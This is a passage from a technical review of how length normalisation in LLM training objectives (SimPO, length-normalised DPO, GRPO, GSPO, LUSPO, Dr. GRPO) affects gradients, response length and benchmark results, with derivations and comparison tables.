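| SimPO | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 52.9 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 15 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 57.3 |

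Only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting model, so the developers tuned it further and used it for the final models. PPO scored 54.5 and 55.5.

The result justified the developers' choice, but it is weak evidence for averaging. They tried six settings for length-normalised DPO and one for standard DPO. The best length-normalised run made one pass through the data, while the standard DPO run made three. When length-normalised DPO made three passes with the other settings unchanged, it scored 53.4, below standard DPO. A single pass might have improved standard DPO's score too. The scores also don't show whether averaging changed the length of the answers, although *Tulu 3* mentions reduced length bias as an intuitive benefit.

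Inadequate tuning is a less likely explanation for SimPO's poor result because two runs with very different coefficients both scored below the starting model. But two runs are few, and *Tulu 3* averaged scores over a broad set of tests, including maths and factual knowledge, while SimPO's advantage in the original experiments was in chat.

### Predictable padding

Averaging can raise a response's score when someone adds text without adding content, although supporters often describe it as neutral about length. Suppose a response has 50 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and someone adds 50 highly predictable tokens, such as a stock closing paragraph, with an average of −0.2. The sum falls from −50 to −60, but the average rises from −1.0 to −0.6. With $\beta = 2$, the response's SimPO score rises by 0.8, more than twice the margin of 0.3 that Meng and colleagues used for Mistral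 7B Instruct.

Training on fixed pairs does not directly reward the model for writing such padding. If the padded response is the rejected one, its higher score gives the pair more weight, and training lowers the response's probability more strongly. If it is the chosen one, the pair seems better learned than it is and gets less weight. The danger is greater when a developer uses average log-probability to choose among answers the model has just written, because the padded answer can then be selected.

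Padding causes a different problem in length-normalised DPO. The reference model also assigns the added tokens high probability, so their log-ratios are close to zero. In the earlier pair, adding 50 such tokens to the rejected response leaves its summed score at 2 but halves its average from 0.04 to 0.02. The two responses then have equal averages, although neither has better content than before. The summed score is therefore neutral to this kind of padding.

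The problem also arises without artificial padding. *REFA* (2024) found that in the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the average uncertainty per token falls as texts get longer. This may be because a model has more context later in a text. Longer responses therefore tend to have higher average log-probabilities before preference training. This fits the finding by Meng and colleagues that SimPO's correlation of 0.34 was similar to that of the model before preference training.

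*REFA* argues that this trend creates a shortcut in objectives that average log-probabilities. Training lowers the scores of rejected responses, and the model can do this by learning to end them early, without learning what was wrong with them. The text of a rejected response is fixed during training, so the shortcut can only work indirectly, by making the tokens that continue the response less likely and leaving more probability for the end token. *REFA* concludes that an objective without a reference model needs both averaging and an explicit control on length.

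### The effective strength of β

Averaging also changes the effect of $\beta$. If both responses in a pair have $T$ tokens, length-normalised DPO is identical to standard DPO with a coefficient of $\beta/T$. A coefficient of 5 then acts like 0.1 for responses of 50 tokens and like 0.01 for responses of 500. A smaller coefficient weakens DPO's pull towards the reference model, so the model can drift further from it on long answers than on short ones.

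*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses this relation to set the coefficient. It averages the two lengths in each training pair, takes the median of these averages over all pairs and multiplies it by 0.05, the coefficient for the sum. A median of 300 tokens would give a coefficient of 15. The summed and averaged score differences are then equal when both responses have the median length, but not otherwise.

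A fair comparison of the two rules therefore requires tuning $\beta$ separately for each. In *Tulu 3*, changing only $\beta$ from 2 to 15 raised the score of length-normalised DPO by almost nine points, while its best run and the standard DPO run differed by only two.

### What the derivation no longer guarantees

Standard DPO aims for the model that maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty over whole responses. A developer could try to recover this guarantee for length-normalised DPO by dividing the penalty by length as well, so that the objective becomes

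$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \frac{\beta}{T}\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The same steps as in DPO's derivation then give, for the best model,

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \frac{\beta}{T_w}\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{T_l}\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \beta\left(\frac{1}{T_w} - \frac{1}{T_l}\right)$$

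Except for the last term, this is the score difference in length-normalised DPO. The last term is small (−0.075 for $\beta = 5$ and lengths of 200 and 50), so minimising the averaged loss comes close to solving this objective.

However, the averaged penalty no longer measures distance from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a 50-token response and a 200-token response a probability of 50% each, and the trained model gives them 40% and 60%. The KL divergence is 0.020. Dividing each log-ratio by the response's length before taking the expectation gives −0.0012 (before multiplying by $\beta$), so the penalty has become a small bonus for moving towards the longer response.

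Some reinforcement-learning methods average the penalty in a safer way. *Distill Where the Student Goes* uses sampled tokens to estimate the KL divergence from its teacher model at each token position, then averages these estimates over the response. Unlike the penalty in the example above, the true average cannot be negative. But the model can still dilute it by adding tokens on which it agrees with the teacher. A summed penalty would stay the same when such tokens are added, but it tends to penalise long answers more heavily. The method's reward also includes a bounded length penalty to discourage runaway answers.

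SimPO departs further from the original objective because it has no reference model. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show that part of it follows from a different goal, which is a high reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible responses. With a bonus of strength $\alpha$, the best model satisfies

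$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) + \alpha \log Z(x)$$

The last term again cancels between two responses to the same prompt, leaving the summed log-probability with no division by length and no margin. Çağatan and Akgün say that both are later additions that the derivation does not imply. The theory therefore does not justify dividing by length, the part of SimPO whose removal reduced performance the most in the experiments by Meng and colleagues.

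Çağatan and Akgün then tested whether an entropy bonus could replace the KL penalty when a model trains on its own new answers. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts and divided the bonus by response length. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, where training with a KL penalty worked well, every model trained with the bonus soon over-optimised, raising its reward while its summaries got worse. Lower rates helped the smallest and largest models, but the smallest did about as well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its starting point. The experiment shows that a KL penalty towards the reference model can prevent over-optimisation when an entropy bonus doesn't, but they ran each setting only once and didn't compare averaging with summing.

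Training on fixed pairs is less risky because the data limit what the model can learn. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO stayed reasonably close to the starting model, which they attribute partly to a small learning rate and varied data. The learning rate then has to do some of the work of the missing penalty. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, these were the results:

| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
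|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| SimPO, learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| SimPO, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| SimPO, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

The best chat model had lost 21 points in school maths. Gemma 2 9B showed no such trade-off, and its GSM8K accuracy stayed between 87.4% and 88.3% at all three learning rates tested. DPO can damage maths ability too. In a separate GSM8K test of Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO lowered accuracy from 68.7% to 54.5%, and SimPO lowered it to 55.7%. When Meng and colleagues added direct training on the chosen responses to SimPO, accuracy recovered to 64.1%, but the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 53.7% to 41.4%.

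### Where SimPO's advantage held

SimPO's lead over DPO narrowed on some measures when Meng and colleagues used a better reward model to label the pairs for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Both methods had a raw win rate of 47.5% on AlpacaEval, but SimPO led by 53.7% to 48.2% after the correction for length because its answers were 11% shorter. On Gemma 2 9B, SimPO led DPO by 72.4% to 67.8% on the length-corrected win rate, but the two were nearly level on Arena-Hard, at 59.1% and 58.9%.

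In a later comparison by a different team, Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback and chose each method's settings using an older version of AlpacaEval.

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 18.2% | 23.7% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 18.8% | 21.7% | 26.7% |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 4.5% | 9.0% | 5.2% |

In the table, SimPO has the advantage in length-controlled win rate on two models but does worse on the third. For OLMo, SimPO worked best with the smallest learning rate, margin and $\beta$ tested, which suggests that larger updates harmed this weaker model. Another variant, length-normalised DPO with an extra term that keeps the combined probability of the two responses near its starting value, beat standard DPO on all three models, with win rates of 25.5%, 25.0% and 9.9%. Because this variant makes two changes at once,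 its gain can't be attributed to length normalisation alone.

Results on maths were less favourable. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 variants of DPO, using five random seeds for each, and SimPO came last. On GSM8K, SimPO scored 38.7% and DPO 49.1%. On another task, SimPO rose to second place among the methods compared, but it scored 26.7% against DPO's 26.5%, so the change of rank means little. ORPO, which like SimPO averages log-probabilities and has no reference model, came first among the 20 variants, so averaging alone cannot explain SimPO's failure. SimPO probably did worse because, unlike ORPO, it does not train directly on the chosen responses. Such training also protected maths ability in Meng and colleagues' experiments.

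The study estimates that the choice of loss usually makes a difference of about one percentage point, compared with about 50 for model size. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, however, recommends SimPO as the default for most developers, partly because of its length normalisation. The review also reports that better preference data improved results by 8%, while switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5%.

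Tuning probably explains part, but not all, of SimPO's original lead. Meng and colleagues searched 12 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO but only three values of $\beta$ for DPO. But R-DPO also had 12 combinations, and SimPO still beat it on all four models.

### What recent open recipes use

Several recent open projects average the log-ratios but keep the reference model. *Limite 1B*, from November 2026, uses a coefficient of 5, the same value used for the final Tülu 3 models. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* also uses length-normalised DPO with a coefficient of 5 for OLMo 2 7B, but sums the log-ratios in its standard DPO experiments.

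*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, trained several families of open models with length-normalised DPO, using a coefficient of 5 for most models. It explicitly follows Tülu 3's recommendation, so its use of length normalisation is not independent evidence that averaging works better. Its statement that DPO is inherently length-normalised is true of the variant it used but not of the original method, as *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) notes.

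*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025), citing work by Ahrabian and colleagues, states that length-normalised DPO produces shorter answers, trains more stably and is less sensitive to settings. The six runs in *Tulu 3* do not support the claim about sensitivity, since their scores ranged from 46.8 to 57.3.

In practice, the case for averaging is clearest when length alone distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trained Qwen3.5 4B on 647 pairs, 447 of which taught a writing style. A model could have satisfied the summed loss on those 447 pairs through length alone, so the study divided each response's log-probability by its length. Averaging makes relying on length less effective, but the model can still learn to prefer the length of the chosen responses because training on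 them also trains it when to stop.

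## The case for averaging within each response in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, as in iterative DPO, the model keeps training on its own new responses, so a small effect of the divisor on length can build up. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) originally used the per-response mean. The main argument for this choice is that it keeps a few long responses from dominating an update.

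### The GRPO objective

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 maths questions. For each question, the current model writes a group of $G$ responses with lengths $T_1$ to $T_G$. Training then raises the following quantity:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{U_1}{T_1}+\dots+\frac{U_G}{T_G}\right)\right], \qquad U_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big(\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,k_{i,t}\Big)$$

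$U_i$ is the total contribution of the tokens in response $i$, and $A_i$ is the response's advantage. This version of GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question, each with at most 1,024 tokens, and scored them with a reward model.

The ratio $w_{i,t}$ is the probability the model currently gives a token, divided by the probability the model gave it when generating the response. Developers often generate a large batch of responses, split it into portions and update the model after each portion. By the later portions, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the responses, and the ratio is meant to correct for this.

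Clipping limits how far repeated updates on the same responses can move the model. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it is 20% more probable than when the model generated it, and a token with a negative advantage stops once it is 20% less probable. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so every token's probability ratio was exactly 1 and clipping had no effect.

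The last term, $k_{i,t}$, is an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model at one token, and it is never negative.

The factor $1/T_i$ averages the objective over the tokens in each response. *DeepSeekMath* explains the group baseline and the KL term when it introduces the objective, but not this factor. The same division appears in a general formula that the paper applies to supervised training, DPO, PPO and GRPO, so it may have been a convention. Most of the arguments for it came from later work.

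### One group under three divisors

Suppose a group has two correct responses, with 100 and 300 tokens, and two wrong ones, with 200 and 1,000. Correct responses get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for correct responses and −1 for wrong ones. Dr. GRPO, which uses the constant divisor, does not divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages are +0.5 and −0.5.

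The table shows the total weight of each response's tokens in the update, ignoring clipping and the KL term. The constant is 1,000, and the figures in brackets are per-token weights in thousandths.

| Response | Per-response mean | Token mean | Constant divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +0.25 (+2.5) | +0.0625 (+0.625) | +0.0125 (+0.125) |
| Correct, 300 tokens | +0.25 (+0.83) | +0.1875 (+0.625) | +0.0375 (+0.125) |
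| Wrong, 200 tokens | −0.25 (−1.25) | −0.125 (−0.625) | −0.025 (−0.125) |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.25 (−0.25) | −0.625 (−0.625) | −0.125 (−0.125) |
| Sum | 0 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

Within this group, the token mean and the constant divisor again differ only in scale, by a factor of five. The per-response mean gives the four responses equal influence, but a token in the short correct response then counts ten times as much as one in the long wrong response.

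### Balance between correct and wrong responses

Each advantage is measured from the group's mean, so the advantages in a group add up to zero. Under the per-response mean, the responses' weights also add up to zero. Under the token mean, the long wrong response has more weight than the other three combined, so the update lowers token probabilities more than it raises them.

Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *EviRover*, make this argument for agents that act over many steps. Their 4-billion-parameter model answers questions about images using ten tools, including image cropping and web search. A failed search, a repeated inspection or an unnecessary step lengthens the trajectory, which is the full record of one attempt. They see no reason why such an attempt should have a larger effect on training just because it contains more tokens. They started from a variant of GRPO that used the token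 mean, which they replaced with the per-response mean.

According to their derivation, the sum of the weights under the token mean is

$$\frac{N\,\mathrm{Cov}(T, A)}{\sum_i T_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of responses in the group and the covariance measures whether longer responses have higher or lower advantages. In the example, the covariance is −200 and the responses have 1,600 tokens in total, which gives 4 × (−200) / 1,600 = −0.5, as in the table. Long trajectories do not even have to fail more often than short ones. The sum is also negative if long trajectories have larger negative advantages when they fail.

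Too much negative weight can make the model less certain. When training lowers the probability of a token the model strongly favoured, the lost probability moves to the alternatives, and the model's choice at that point becomes more random. Fan and colleagues argue that the token mean amplifies this effect when long trajectories carry more of the negative advantage.

However, the derivation applies the weights to the average gradient of a response's tokens, whereas the policy gradient uses the sum. If we use the sum, the token mean weights each response in proportion to its advantage, and these weights add up to zero. The per-response mean's weights are then unbalanced, because it divides each advantage by a different length. The length bias that Fan and colleagues describe is therefore a departure from equal weight per response, not from the gradient of the expected reward. Their point about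 certainty is less affected, because in the example the token mean does push down three times as many tokens as it pushes up.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends switching to the per-response mean when responses grow longer but accuracy does not improve, but its explanation is unreliable. It says that the token mean spreads the penalty for a long wrong answer thinly over many tokens and that Dr. GRPO was designed to remove this bias. In fact, the per-response mean spreads the penalty this way, and Dr. GRPO's developers blame it for making wrong responses longer. A developer who follows the guide's advice could therefore be adding the cause of the growth.

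### How many responses effectively count

Long responses can also dominate an update when length has nothing to do with correctness. Fan and colleagues measure this with the effective sample size, which estimates how many equally weighted responses would be worth as much as the unequally weighted ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i T_i\right)^2}{\sum_i T_i^2} = \frac{N}{1 + \mathrm{CV}^2}$$

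CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean. The four responses in the example have an effective sample size of about 2.2 under the token mean and 4 under the per-response mean.

The loss of effective sample size is larger for agents, because a few attempts can be many times longer than the rest. Fan and colleagues sampled eight attempts per question. If seven of these had 1,000 tokens and one had 20,000, the effective sample size under the token mean would be only 1.8, and the outcome of the long attempt would largely determine the update for that question.

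The formula assumes that the average gradient is equally noisy for every response. An average over 1,000 tokens is usually less noisy than one over 100, so giving longer responses more weight has some benefit. Under the per-response mean, much of the noise can come from the shortest responses. The argument for averaging within each response is strongest when a very long trajectory consists mostly of repeated steps that contain little new information.

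*EviRover* does not include a model trained in the same way with the token mean, so its results do not show how much the divisor mattered. The final model scored about 30 points higher than the starting model on average across five kinds of task, but supervised training on example trajectories produced much of this gain. On counting tasks, for example, accuracy rose from 19.2% to 42.8% after supervised training and to 50.0% after reinforcement learning.

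### Response length and the size of a safe step

Another argument for length normalisation concerns the size of training steps. *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (Suk and Duan, 2025) studies how large a step can be before training fails in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

For a single prompt, they compare the average gradient of the log-probability of correct responses with that of wrong responses. The difference between these, which they call the Gradient Gap, is the direction that makes correct responses more likely. Let $\Delta$ be the size of the gap, $p$ the share of responses that are correct and $T$ the typical response length. Under some simplifying assumptions, training converges if the step size $\eta$ stays below a limit of the order

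$$\eta \lesssim \Delta\,\frac{1-p}{T}$$

Longer responses therefore require smaller steps. A change in the model's parameters affects the probability of every token, and these effects accumulate over the response. Suk and Duan also construct a case in which overly large steps make the success rate fall towards zero, even though every step is in a direction that should improve it. They consider such a failure plausible for language models. A question usually has many different wrong responses but only a few kinds of correct ones. When steps are large, the greater variety among the wrong responses can outweigh the expected improvement.

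Suk and Duan then compared this limit with the step sizes of two methods. GRPO's step size is proportional to $\Delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}/T$, so it shrinks with length as the theory requires. Dr. GRPO's is proportional to $\Delta\,p(1-p)$, which does not depend on length. If responses grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, the safe step would fall to a quarter. GRPO's step would shrink by the same factor if $p$ and $\Delta$ stayed the same, whereas a developer using Dr. GRPO might have to lower the learning rate. They suggest that this may explain why length normalisation makes training more stable.

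Their analysis supports taking a smaller step when responses are typically longer, but not dividing each response by its own length. To obtain GRPO's step size, they replace the individual lengths with one typical length for the prompt. The token mean also takes smaller steps when responses become longer, because it divides by the number of responses times their average length.

The argument is also weaker when the optimiser is AdamW, which many projects use, including *EviRover*. AdamW rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so if every gradient becomes four times smaller, it eventually takes steps of nearly the same size as before. A division that affects all responses equally therefore changes much less than the formula suggests, though it can still matter when lengths change suddenly.

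Suk and Duan trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on three maths datasets. Accuracy rose with accumulated progress along the Gradient Gap, much as they had predicted. But they used GRPO in all three runs, so they did not test whether dividing by length made training more stable.

### GSPO: averaging inside the probability ratio

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) also divide by length in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO), but inside the probability ratio. The team, which works on Alibaba's Qwen models, developed GSPO because GRPO had become unstable with large models and long responses. Some of their models collapsed during training, and returning to an earlier checkpoint and retuning the settings often did not help.

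"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" attributes GRPO's unstable training to its token-level probability ratios. A probability ratio can correct for the difference between an old and a new model when it is averaged over many samples. GRPO has only one sampled token at each position, so the paper argues that its ratios mainly add noise, which accumulates over long responses. It also argues that the ratio should apply to the whole response because the reward does.

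The probability ratio of a whole response is the product of its token ratios, which can become extremely large or small. If every token in a 100-token response has become 1% more probable, the product is $1.01^{100}$, or about 2.7. For 1,000 tokens, it is about 21,000. GSPO therefore raises the product to the power $1/T$:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/T_i} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log w_{i,t}\right)$$

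This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, and it equals 1.01 for both responses. Zheng and colleagues include the exponent because, without it, a few tokens could change the ratio drastically, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping limits.

GSPO multiplies each response's advantage by $s_i$ and clips the whole response at once. Its objective contains no explicit average over token losses, but one appears in the gradient:

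$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} s_i A_i\,\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla\log\pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})\right]$$

Differentiating $s_i$ brings the exponent $1/T_i$ down as a factor, so GSPO has the same divisor as GRPO. In the example with four responses, it would produce the same weights before clipping. However, GSPO gives all tokens in a response the same ratio, while GRPO gives each token its own.

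Zheng and colleagues compared GRPO and GSPO on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, which activates only some of its parts, called experts, for each token. They used four updates per batch. After one update, about 10% of the experts activated for the same response had changed, so the token ratios fluctuated strongly. GRPO converged properly only when the researchers recorded the original choice of experts and reused it during training. GSPO worked without this step and reached higher scores in maths and programming for the same amount of computation.

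Clipping also discarded about a hundred times as many tokens in GSPO as in GRPO. Zheng and colleagues set GSPO's clipping limits at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. GSPO still performed better, which they interpret as a sign that GRPO's token-level updates are noisy. Both methods divide by each response's length, so the comparison is evidence about ratios and clipping, not about whether response length is a better divisor than another.

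Later work questions whether GSPO needs to weight responses by its ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, also a mixture-of-experts model, using GSPO's clipping rule with and without the ratio as a weight. The two learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that GSPO works because it stops learning from responses whose probability has changed too much, and that the exact weight of the remaining responses matters less.

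### What the exponent leaves uncorrected

The exponent also changes what the ratio measures. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the unnormalised ratio of a whole response is an unbiased correction, but this ratio varies too much from sample to sample. GSPO's version varies less but is biased. *ReSPO* (2026) objects that GSPO gives a short and a long response the same weight when their average log-ratios are equal, even if the probability of the long one has changed far more in total.

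GSPO's clipping lets the total probability of a long response rise more than that of a short one. With an upper limit of 1.0004, GSPO keeps learning from a correct response of 100 tokens until its total probability has risen by 4%, and from one of 1,000 tokens until it has risen by 49%.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, remove the exponent and use the raw ratio $W$ of the whole response. To prevent extreme values, they replace $W$ with a weight that is 1 when $W = 1$ and falls smoothly towards zero when $W$ becomes very large or very small:

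$$\phi(W) = W^{c_1}\,e^{\,c_2(1-W)}$$

They compared average accuracy on four maths benchmarks, with generation batches eight times as large as the portions used for each update:

| Model | GRPO | GSPO | VESPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 26.8% | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 54.6% | 56.4% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B Base | 57.0% | 59.1% | 70.0% |

These results show that a method can work with whole-response ratios and no exponent. They do not isolate the exponent's effect, because VESPO also replaces hard clipping and, in its formula, sums the token gradients without dividing by length.

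VESPO, which uses the raw ratio, is also biased by length. Suppose every token in two correct responses has become 0.1% more probable. With the paper's settings of $c_1 = 2$ and $c_2 = 3$, a response of 100 tokens keeps a weight of 0.89, while one of 1,000 tokens keeps 0.04. VESPO may therefore discard a long response because of small changes that add up across its tokens, whereas GSPO ignores this accumulation. A developer who trains on long responses may reasonably prefer GSPO's bias. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of agents that learn several tasks in sequence, uses GSPO for every task on the grounds that token ratios become unstable over long trajectories.

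### LUSPO's objection to GSPO

In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that the per-response mean does more harm in GSPO than in GRPO. They trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with each method, keeping all other settings identical. Responses became longer with GRPO and much shorter with GSPO.

Liu, Yin and colleagues explain that the per-response mean gives each token less weight in a longer response. Among correct responses, it therefore raises the probability of tokens in short ones more strongly, which favours short answers. Among wrong responses, it lowers the probability of tokens in long ones less strongly, which favours long answers. They argue that these effects roughly offset each other in GRPO because positive and negative weights balance.

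Clipping can upset this balance. GSPO discards many more tokens than GRPO, and developers often set the upper limit further from 1 than the lower one. Wrong responses therefore reach their limit sooner than correct ones, so clipping removes more of them. If it removed both wrong responses in the example, each token of the correct 100-token response would have three times the weight of a token in the correct 300-token one, which would tend to make responses shorter.

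The correction, called LUSPO, multiplies each response's term in the GSPO objective by the response's length. This cancels the $1/T_i$ in the gradient, so a token's weight no longer depends on the length of its response. The ratio $s_i$ keeps its exponent, and clipping still applies to whole responses. LUSPO therefore combines GSPO's ratio with the constant divisor, apart from a constant factor.

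Liu, Yin and colleagues trained two text models on maths problems and the image model on questions about charts, diagrams and science. The table shows average accuracy, with the average response length on the validation set in brackets where they report it.

| Model and benchmarks | Before training | GSPO | LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Base, four maths tests | 25.5% | 37.3% (2,611) | 41.3% (3,940) |
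| Qwen3 30B-A3B Instruct, AIME 2024 and 2025 | 58.6% | 68.0% (6,757) | 80.0% (11,014) |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B Instruct, six image-based tests | 39.2% | 43.6% | 45.6% |

The largest improvement was on AIME 2025, a test with only 30 questions, where the 30-billion-parameter model scored 76.3% with LUSPO and 59.2% with GSPO. GRPO averaged 44.0% on the image-based tests, slightly above GSPO. LUSPO's lead on these tests came mostly from two of the six. On a third, DynaMath, the paper lists a gain of 0.7 points over GSPO, but its scores are 24.6% for LUSPO and 25.9% for GSPO.

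LUSPO differs from GSPO only in the factor $T_i$, so comparing the two tests the divisor more directly than comparing GRPO with GSPO. The result suggests that dividing by each response's length can reduce accuracy when combined with GSPO's clipping. The text models trained with LUSPO also wrote responses that were 51% and 63% longer. Liu, Yin and colleagues think the extra length gives the models room for more reasoning, which is plausible for hard maths problems. But the experiment does not show which method would be more accurate if both used the same number of tokens.

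In another of their experiments, responses grew longer even with GSPO when they added harder maths problems to the image model's training data, which shows that the divisor alone did not cause the short responses. LUSPO still scored higher, at 45.9% compared with 43.6%, so its advantage did not depend on preventing a collapse in length.

The explanation based on clipping is less certain than the results. The clipping limits in these experiments were 0.002 and 0.0025, more than six times as wide as those Zheng and colleagues used for GSPO. Liu, Yin and colleagues did not vary the limits or test GSPO with equal limits on both sides. If lost balance causes the shortening, equal limits should reduce it even with the per-response mean.

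## The case for a constant divisor: Dr. GRPO

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which predates LUSPO, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) objected to GRPO's division by each response's own length. DeepSeek had trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first teaching it from example answers, and its responses grew longer as training went on. Many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that some of the growth may come from the divisor.

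Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") replaces GRPO's response-length divisor with a constant and drops the division by the group's standard deviation, so any comparison between the two methods involves both changes.

### A policy gradient without a length term

The policy gradient multiplies a response's reward by the sum of its token gradients. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward does not change the expected result, because

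$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)\big] = b\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible responses always add up to 1, so no change in the parameters can alter their total. With the group's mean reward $\bar R$ as the baseline, the gradient for a group of $G$ responses is

$$\nabla J \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(R_i-\bar R)\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla\log\pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})\right]$$

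The length $T_i$ appears only as the upper limit of the inner sum, and nothing divides by it.

The two sides are proportional rather than equal because $\bar R$ includes the response's own reward. This multiplies the expected update by $(G-1)/G$, or seven eighths for a group of eight, but leaves its direction unchanged. Liu, Chen and colleagues show this by rewriting the advantage as a multiple of the one used in RLOO, an older method that compares each response's reward with the mean reward of the others.

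Dividing the whole expression by a constant also changes only its size. Liu, Chen and colleagues use the generation budget, the maximum number of tokens the model may write, and note that other constants work too. In the code, the divisor becomes a fixed number instead of the response's token count.

### What dividing by length adds

Once each response's contribution is divided by its length $T$, the baseline no longer drops out. Write $S$ for the gradient of the response's log-probability and $J$ for the expected reward, which equals the success rate when rewards are 0 or 1. The update then has two parts:

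$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-J}{T}\,S\right] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R}{T}\right] - J\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\right]$$

where the $J$ in front of the last term counts as a fixed number. The first part favours correct responses that are short. The second comes entirely from the baseline and pushes towards longer responses, whether or not they are correct.

Another way to read the formula is that each response earns an effective reward of $(R-J)/T$. At two success rates, this gives:

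| Response | Effective reward at J = 0.2 | Effective reward at J = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +0.008 | +0.002 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +0.0008 | +0.0002 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.002 | −0.008 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.0002 | −0.0008 |

A correct response always earns more than a wrong one, but short correct responses gain the most and long wrong responses lose the least. A model that cannot solve a problem can still reduce its penalty by writing more. With a constant divisor, length would not affect any of the four values.

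The division also affects text that every response in a group shares, such as an identical opening sentence, even though shared text cannot explain why some responses succeeded and others failed. If every token has equal weight, the advantages add up to zero, so their effects on the shared sentence cancel. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that dividing by length breaks this cancellation because it gives tokens in shorter responses more weight. In the earlier group of four responses, the per-token weights under the per-response mean add up to about +1.8 thousandths. The update therefore makes the shared opening more likely, although it led to as many wrong answers as correct ones.

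### Accuracy and the direction of the length effect

A common prediction is that dividing by length makes responses longer when accuracy is low and shorter when it is high. The division favours longer responses among the wrong ones and shorter responses among the correct ones, and most responses are wrong at a success rate of 20% but correct at 80%. Liu, Yin and colleagues make this prediction in their paper on LUSPO, although they expect the effect to be small in GRPO.

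Counting responses is not enough, however, because the size of the advantage also depends on accuracy. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) writes the gradient with a mean baseline as

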